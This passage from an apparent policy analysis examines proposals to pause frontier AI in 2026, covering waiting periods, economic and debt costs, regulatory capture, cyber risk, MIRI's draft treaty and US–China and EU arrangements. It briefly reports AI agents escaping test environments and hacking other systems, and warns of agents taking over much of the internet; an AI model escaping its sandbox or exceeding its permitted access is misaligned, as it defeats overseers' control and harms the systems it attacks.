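A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more. If k is 2, a 60-day wait delays progress by 30 days, and the next model adds another delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test two waiting periods. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. Lifland similarly found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

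These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project also wants a full pause in AI research, so it has a reason to be unimpressed by smaller steps. Still, Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks at most.

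The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic also used the time for other work. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the race even if Lifland is right about the danger. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

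In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of the waiting periods would gain that much time. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait gains 2.1 days for each day of waiting. If that ratio held, gaining a year would require waiting about 174 days after every new model. The ratio is lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one, so the wait would probably have to be longer still. The economic assumptions matter little for the pauses that companies have accepted so far, but a great deal for a pause long enough to gain the time Amodei wants.

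### Can investors and lenders wait?

Investors evidently didn't treat Anthropic's six-week delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons. The company had joined the Nasdaq earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had dipped below that the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November the shares were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, The Straits Times reported.

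A longer pause would cost shareholders more, because much of an AI company's value lies in profits they expect years from now. Suppose that a pause pushes those profits back by t years, and investors discount future money at a rate of r a year. The profits then lose this share of their present value:

1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, delaying the profits from new models by 90 days cuts their present value by about 2 per cent. A two-year delay cuts it by 17 per cent and a ten-year delay by 61 per cent. Profits from existing models would continue, which would reduce the overall loss. But if nobody knew when the pause would end, investors would probably assume a long delay.

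Lenders are more exposed than they used to be. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* projects roughly $940 billion for 2026 and over $1.3 trillion for 2027.

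The companies cover the gap with debt and leases. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* counts about $520 billion in bonds issued by the large cloud companies and another $250 billion or so in financing for particular data centres and other projects. These companies have also signed leases worth about $675 billion that have not yet begun. A pause would not cancel the leases, so the companies would still have to pay rent as it came due.

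Van Nieuwerburgh warns that this financing puts heavy debts on individual data centres, where outsiders find them harder to see. Suppose a developer borrowed 85 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and a two-year pause reduced its value by 17 per cent. The loan would then be larger than the data centre's value. The lender would still be safe as long as the tenant paid the rent, and most tenants are rich. But the cloud companies among them rely on AI developers, some of which are losing money, to use the computing power.

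OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A ban on training might reduce its losses at first by removing a large cost. But the company would still have to honour its existing computing contracts and raise money from investors who had been promised better models.

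The economic cost of a pause depends largely on whether the chips could be used for other work. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment loses its value over five years, the owner loses about $15 million a day whether or not anyone uses it. Under Amodei's waiting period, the chips could stay in use. Under a long ban on training, they would stay in use only if customers wanted enough output from existing models to replace the training work. That seems plausible while chips are scarce, but less so for the chips that companies have ordered for 2027.

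### The charge of regulatory capture

A pause could also help some of the companies it restrains. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies had shaped a rule for their own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. Some on the left share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

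VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, since anyone can download and customise some of them with few safeguards. That is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't explain how a startup would pay for compliance. Amodei's terms are a better reply, because a company looking for legal protection would be unlikely to ask for them. In the passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks for a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas, and writes that complying with the law should not protect an AI company from being sued.

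Sacks's argument about fixed costs applies better to the audits and risk assessments in Amodei's plan than to the waiting period. Only a company with a much stronger frontier model would have to wait, and the leader has the most to lose from a delay. If the law compared each new model with the best existing one, a company that was catching up might not have to wait.

A long ban on training is more open to the charge of protecting established companies, because it would preserve the companies' current ranking. Those already selling strong models could keep selling them without paying to train successors, and no newcomer could overtake them. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a line critics could quote against him.

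The companies also can't simply agree to slow down, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A voluntary pause across the industry therefore depends on a legal exemption, ideally arranged before the crisis. None of this shows whether the danger is real, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also necessary.

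### How much growth would a government give up?

Politicians who believe that AI is holding up the economy will be reluctant to pause AI. In late 2025 Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession", as quoted in Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centres, according to Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*.

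The economist Jason Furman estimated a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened if spending on data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. About one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output, so the building boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

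If the building stopped and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman describes that as nothing like a recession. The disagreement with Sacks is probably mostly about imports, since AI investment looks far more important if one counts all the spending without subtracting imported equipment. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also concludes that growth would probably stay positive, but warns that a disorderly fall in the markets could create enough uncertainty to reduce demand further.

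The stock market is the bigger risk. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Econbrowser cites an estimate that households spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar of share value they lose. At that rate, a pause that wiped out $10 trillion of share value would cut household spending by about $270 billion a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 per cent.

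The economic cost of a pause depends less on the work it stops than on what investors expect to follow it. A 60-day pause announced as the first step towards a ban could do more damage than a one-year pause that investors believe will end on schedule.

A pause would remove little of what AI already adds to output, provided existing services keep running. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far, although they did most of that work in June. The larger loss would be what later models could have done. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year pause might delay those cures by up to two years, and a forecast of next year's GDP would not include that loss.

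Governments have accepted far larger losses in an emergency. American output fell by about 9 per cent in the first half of 2020, partly because states closed businesses to slow the coronavirus. After a disaster with visible victims, losing half a point of growth would probably not stop a determined government. Without such a disaster, the political will has been missing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings in September ran into "political intransigence" in Washington. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

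### Lifting the pause

Supporters of a temporary pause have to assume that somebody can end it. For example, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April. A federal judge blocked the order in June, and the government issued a new one in July. Officials lifted it in October, several weeks early, but they did not approve the first comparable new well until the end of February 2011, because companies first had to satisfy new safety rules. The government later estimated that the halt had temporarily reduced employment on the Gulf Coast by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, fewer than it had feared, partly because companies kept many of their workers.

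The oil stayed where it was during those months, but chips and training methods would keep improving during an AI pause unless the pause covered them too. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI measured, it would be about 3.3 times as large after a year. A developer could then start with a much bigger training run than anyone had tried before, and the first model after the pause might be a larger advance than the one the pause was meant to prevent.

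That jump would be smaller if companies stopped buying chips during the pause, but then investors and chipmakers would lose more money. The drafts can't easily avoid both an abrupt restart and a higher economic cost.

The decision to restart could be just as contentious. A fixed date would reassure lenders, but it might arrive before the safety research was finished. Lifland wants to prevent the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and expects that to take many years. Meanwhile, companies and their lenders would have a strong incentive to persuade officials that that standard had been met.

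### After an investment crash

A pause that followed a crash would add less to these costs, because the crash would already have imposed some of them. If investors had stopped funding data centres and share prices had fallen, the economy would already have lost Furman's half a point of growth. Officials would be stopping work that few people could still pay for. Companies might even welcome a rule that stopped their competitors from spending too.

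Several economists think a crash is possible. Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, said in November that the AI boom was probably a bubble, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* cites a Bank of America survey in which almost 40 per cent of fund managers thought AI capital spending was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds.

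Those debts are also why a government might rescue the companies. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025 and withdrew the idea after a public outcry. Officials might return to it if a crash threatened insurers and pension funds. If the government lent public money against data centres, it would want them to earn enough to repay the loans. A pause would then reduce the value of the government's own collateral, and the Treasury could become the strongest opponent of a pause.

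A rescue would also give officials unusual power over the companies. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it required a restructuring and pushed out the chief executive. A government rescuing an AI developer could make a pause in training a condition of the money, without a new law. Whether it would depends on who negotiated the rescue. Officials trying to calm the markets in a single weekend would be unlikely to think of AI safety unless somebody had already written a clause requiring the pause.

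A crash also would not by itself pause AI development, because the chips would still exist and bankrupt owners would sell them cheaply. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, buyers got fibre-optic networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. If the same happened with data centres, a company or government with cash could train a larger model than before for less money, even while construction had stopped. A drafter who treated falling investment as proof that AI development had slowed could leave out the rule needed to slow it.

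### After an AI-enabled cyberattack

A major cyberattack would create political support for a pause, but it would also create a reason against one. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in July's incident, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. After such an attack, many people would want to stop the next generation of models, but the engineers repairing the damage might want those models sooner so they could find flaws before the attackers did.

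Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. They have time to respond because a developer found the weakness first. If a pause had prevented Anthropic from training those models, the weakness would still exist, and defenders would be relying on attackers not to find it.

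Flaws must also be patched once they are found, however, and hurried patches can break things. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

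That is evidence, though only from one agency, that existing models can already find flaws faster than some organisations can safely fix them. If so, a stronger model that found more flaws might not help defenders much at first, because they would need engineers to test the patches and perhaps spare systems to test them on. The model might also help with the testing, which would weaken this argument. The 18,000 issues that Anthropic fixed during its delay also suggest that defenders can make progress without a new generation of models, though the total doesn't show how serious those issues were.

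The kind of pause matters more here than in a crash. Amodei's waiting period would let defenders use a new model on its first day, because it restricts only research on future models. A ban on training would leave them with their existing models. Anthropic's decision to stop general release of new frontier models, announced along with the training delay, falls between the two. It keeps the models from most attackers and most defenders, unless the company gives selected defenders access, as it did with Mythos.

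After a cyberattack, the case for a ban on training depends heavily on whether rival countries would stop as well. Criminals who rely on American companies' models would get no stronger ones during the ban, and defenders could use the time to fix the vulnerabilities that existing models had found. But a state that kept training its own models, or a group with access to them, would become more capable while defenders were limited to existing models.

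## Would the alliances the proposals depend on survive the crisis?

A government can order its own developers to stop, but it needs other governments' help to stop foreign ones. Congress could pass any of the American bills without consulting an ally. MIRI's draft treaty would have the two strongest rivals in AI govern the technology together, and several smaller countries would have to open their chip factories to both.

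### Which governments each measure needs

An American company can usually switch off a model on foreign servers from its own offices. If it can't or won't, the shutdown depends on the host government, because only local police can enter the building. That government could also obstruct a shutdown. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended it to cover sanctions on Iran. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more. A similar law against shutdown orders would probably only delay them. Allied governments have had more reason to consider such a law since June 2026, when users in their countries lost access to two Anthropic models overnight.

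A licensing scheme depends less on allies because one country can keep unlicensed models off its own market. However, that country can't examine a model that a foreign laboratory uses only internally.

A compute cap would need the cooperation of the governments that control chip production. Inspectors would have to visit TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands. Japan is just as important because its companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which chipmakers print patterns. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes nearly all the machines that apply photoresist for ASML's most advanced equipment.

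These governments could enforce an embargo more easily than an inspection system. One indispensable supplier can stop an outsider from building an advanced factory by refusing to sell to it, but tracking every new chip requires all the producers to admit inspectors. If each of the four governments independently has a 0.8 chance of cooperating in a crisis, the chance that at least one refuses to sell is 0.998, and the chance that all four admit inspectors is 0.41. The first figure is too high, because an outsider can keep using machines it already owns and a crisis would put similar pressure on all four governments. Even so, an embargo would probably last longer than the inspections.

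An embargo takes time to organise. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect nine months later, in July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September, eleven months after the American ones. No emergency was under way at the time. Allies in the supply chain also quarrel. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour, and it did not fully relax the controls until 2023.

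A lasting pause needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

| Measure | Governments it needs | What they would have to do |
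|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Hosts of the model's servers | Allow the shutdown, and enforce it if the company refuses |
| Licensing | Home governments of foreign developers | Give examiners access to models outside the market |
| Compute cap | United States, China, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Admit inspectors and stop sales to outsiders |
| Short pause | None, if rivals are far enough behind | Nothing |
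| Lasting pause | United States and China, then everyone close behind them | Stop their own developers and let others check |

### How MIRI's coalition would form

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the treaty in stages, since they do not expect governments to sign it all at once. They offer the path as an illustration, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels between officials, warn each other of very large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

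A crisis could push governments to skip the early stages, which would be a mistake if those stages build the trust and inspection methods that the later ones need. Inspectors who had never tried to verify what a data centre was doing would have to learn how during the emergency.

Other countries would join partly because members could buy AI chips. Under Article VI, sales between members would be presumptively approved and sales to anyone else presumptively denied. This would reverse American policy by letting China, as a member, buy the chips that Washington now restricts, provided it let inspectors monitor them. Importing chipmaking machines would still require American consent. Access to chips would give Beijing a real reason to join, but it would be a large concession for Washington, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI.

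The countries that supply the chip industry would get much less say. The two-member council could invite others to its discussions or admit them later, but until it admitted them, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and the amendments would apply to everyone. The Dutch government would have to let ASML's exports depend on a council where China had a veto and the Netherlands had no seat. The draft seems to assume that smaller allies will accept this if the two largest powers agree. They might, since Washington has strong legal and commercial leverage over ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines because their light sources are made in San Diego.

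### Checking members and stopping outsiders

Members would mostly use their own intelligence services to check each other. They would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The treaty's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, by inspectors it had approved.

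Article XII deals with anyone who builds superintelligence anyway, including countries that never joined. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its data centres by military force. An attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, keep the action proportionate, stop once the danger had passed and annex no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

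The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member could therefore become a target of such an attack by training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a modest amount by 2026 standards. Any member could decide for itself that the evidence was credible, and the council would review the decision only afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat of force openly makes it more likely to deter, and that states would use force against a danger this large whatever the treaty said. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Russia or India, which both have them, would be far riskier, and a country that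 had never signed the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate.

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Article XII. These conditions would deter a small country but would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. If either left, the council would lose half its founding members.

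### Former enemies against a shared threat

The hopeful argument for an American–Chinese coalition is that a common danger has united enemies before. Winston Churchill had wanted to crush the Bolsheviks after the Russian Revolution. On the evening of 22 June 1941, hours after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he promised that Britain would help the Soviets. Three weeks later the two governments signed an agreement to fight together and make no separate peace.

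That alliance formed quickly because its members agreed on who the threat was. German armies were attacking the Soviet Union, and German aircraft had been bombing London. In an AI crisis, American and Chinese officials might each see the other country's laboratories as the threat. Under the MIRI treaty, both would have to see the technology itself as the threat, whoever builds it, and that would include the work of their own leading companies.

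An AI treaty would most need its partners to be open with each other about their most powerful technology. The wartime alliance against Germany lacked that openness. The United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from Stalin throughout the war, and Soviet spies stole its secrets. Britain could still fight Germany without inspecting Soviet factories.

Cold War arms control is a better precedent, and most of Scher and colleagues' examples come from it. Washington and Moscow regarded each other as the threat and still accepted intrusive checks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. So a coalition does not need a common outside enemy. But the missile treaty took six years to negotiate and START took nine. Both sides could also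 count missiles and launchers more easily than anyone can check what a chip is computing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks on AI between China and the US grew partly out of trade negotiations. The two countries' teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). The connection gives each side more to bargain with, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could stop the safety talks.

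At a summit in Washington later that month, the governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. But the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments signed no formal AI agreement.

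Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a channel through which the United States and China can promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models. Two months after the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also plan to share good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). That could prove more useful than the channel, since governments that test models in similar ways will find it easier to agree on what went wrong.

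Even a well-staffed channel works only if the other government agrees to talk. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs, and China declined because of the same dispute that had made the call necessary.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase commits neither side to much until someone defines it. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement extends a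 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons and resembles the declarations in MIRI's first stage, while the incident channel belongs to the second. Neither the agreement nor the channel restricts the training of any model.

The disagreements were at least as clear. Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders left their differences over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this could strain the détente. MIRI's treaty would instead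 reward China for joining by giving it access to chips.

### Emergency arrangements in China and Europe

China has prepared more for an AI emergency than people in many American debates assume. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security as a danger alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law has four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, dealing with the damage and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The most detailed English account of these preparations is Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which first appeared in November 2025.

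Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must also register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues find that the existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to specific safeguards that would apply if a model crosses a threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed such a system, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that could stop further development or release.

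Chinese political language about AI risk has become stronger since then. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay does not commit China to any policy, and such warnings also serve China's interest in slowing a competitor with better chips. But a shared threat can unite the two sides only if both believe in it, and on this evidence the Chinese leadership may be closer to MIRI's view than Trump is. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI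 could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

The European Union can act on its own. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission could use these powers to keep a dangerous American model from European customers, but not to stop its developer from running it in Texas.

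Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary European code of practice under which providers report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days. An American developer that waited until each deadline could report an attack on a power grid to European authorities almost two weeks before it told American ones, unless it also had to report to a US state.

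Europe's response to the escape of OpenAI's models in July shows how an ally might react to an accident in an American laboratory. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission and Congress are responding to the incident separately, and a company could soon face conflicting demands from them.

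### Agreeing on who caused the crisis

A coalition against a threat needs to agree on what happened. Chatham House gives the example of December 2024, when the United Kingdom and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat, which sent a strong political signal and showed that they would respond together. It contrasts this with COVID-19, whose origin remained uncertain. Rival accounts of the origin fed political division and conspiracy theories, and made cooperation on a future pandemic harder.

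Better evidence was only part of the difference. Britain and the EU already trusted each other and already regarded Russia as hostile, so they risked little by issuing a joint statement. The argument over COVID-19 set the United States and its allies against China, which controlled much of the evidence. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the next month China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said it was responding to unfairly low prices, but few Australians believed that.

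Sharing all the evidence might not settle such a dispute. Suppose investigators trace an AI-assisted attack to servers in China, and this finding is five times as likely if Beijing ordered the attack as if it did not. A government that initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Beijing was responsible should now think the chance is 83 per cent. A government that started at 5 per cent should rise only to 21 per cent. To reach 83 per cent, the second government would need evidence that was 95 times as likely, rather than five times, if Beijing ordered the attack. Both governments would be reasoning correctly, but one might be ready to impose sanctions while the other still wanted more evidence.

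Unlike a missile strike, an AI attack could also leave allies disagreeing about who is to blame even when they agree on all the facts. If criminals in one country use an open model from a second to attack a third, the victim could blame the criminals, the developer, or the government that allowed the model's release.

Chatham House suggests creating rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already run tests together. It considers groups that already trust each other, such as the EU or the Five Eyes intelligence partners, the most practical basis for these teams. The teams would help allies reach a common view quickly. But China would have little reason to accept findings from investigators who all came from rival governments, and a compute cap or a lasting pause depends most on China's cooperation.

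### Different crises, different coalitions

The coalitions in this table are inferences about what each crisis would do to trust.

| Crisis | Who would probably cooperate | Who might hold out |
|---|---|---|
| An attack blamed on a rival | The victim's existing allies | The accused government and its partners |
| A war over Taiwan | Each side's own allies | The other side, and countries that trade with both |
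| A rival's sudden lead | Countries that are behind | The leader |
| An investment crash | Countries whose companies have lost most | Countries building cheaper models |
| An accident at one laboratory | Most governments, if the facts are clear | The government responsible for the laboratory |

After an attack that Washington blamed on China, American allies would find it easier to tighten export controls, share intelligence and accept shutdown orders. A treaty with China would be nearly impossible, at least for a while. If MIRI's agreement were already in force, the attack could destroy it. Under Article XII, the United States could act against Chinese data centres once it decided it had credible evidence of a forbidden project, and China could treat the accusation as a pretext.

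A war over Taiwan would divide the governments that a compute cap depends on. The United States and Japan would probably be on the same side. South Korea would depend on American protection, but Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that Beijing could seize. The Netherlands would face heavy pressure to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. These allies could impose a strong embargo, and they might even agree to limit their own compute. But a cap that covered only one side would be hard to sustain, since each army would want better AI than its enemy.

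If one country suddenly took the lead in AI, the countries behind it would want limits, and the leader would suspect them of trying to hold it back. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority control atomic energy, and offered to give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union feared the plan would preserve the American advantage, and wanted the United States to disarm first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Both countries understood how destructive the technology was, but neither would accept being the weaker one while the controls took effect.

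A crash could increase the number of countries an agreement has to include. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that a market correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper, open ones, which would help smaller countries compete. Many governments already want "sovereign AI" (systems that do not depend on foreign suppliers), and Bego thinks the trend could eventually produce competing political blocs. She acknowledges that her forecast is speculative. If she is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover less of the industry each year, and foreign inspectors would have more difficulty getting access to companies with close military ties.

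### When a shared scare brings rivals together

The best evidence for the optimistic case comes from accidents and near misses. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Relations between the superpowers were poor, yet at a meeting in Vienna that August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of the accident. On 26 September governments adopted two international conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect a month later, and one on assistance.

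The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958 without success. By the end of August 1963, they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both cases fit Chatham House's argument that a crisis can make a stalled agreement possible.

An accident at an AI laboratory might work the same way. Nobody would have attacked anyone, so other governments could offer help without accusing the host of an act of war. Other developers would recognise their own methods in the failure. The American and Chinese governments already have a dialogue to build on, which would save weeks.

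But the agreements that followed the nuclear scares required much less than a compute cap would. The Chernobyl convention requires a government to report an accident that could affect its neighbours, and the hotline only required both sides to maintain it. The test ban left out underground explosions because neither side could reliably detect them without inspectors on the other's territory. If they were frightened, Washington and Beijing could plausibly agree within months to warn each other of escaped models, or to suspend one obviously dangerous kind of experiment. Admitting foreign inspectors to every large data centre would be a much bigger step, and the nuclear powers took another quarter of a century to agree to anything comparable.

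The Chernobyl accident was also impossible to hide, because its radiation crossed borders and anyone with a detector could measure it. A dangerous AI incident might stay within one laboratory's network, and other governments would then learn of it only if someone inside the laboratory chose to tell them.

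## Can a proposal be drafted to survive a failed assumption?

A drafter can decide how much of a measure will still work if an ally stops cooperating or a chip factory closes, though no wording can prevent either event. Most of the tools for this come from other areas of law, and each has a drawback.

### Stating assumptions and separating the parts

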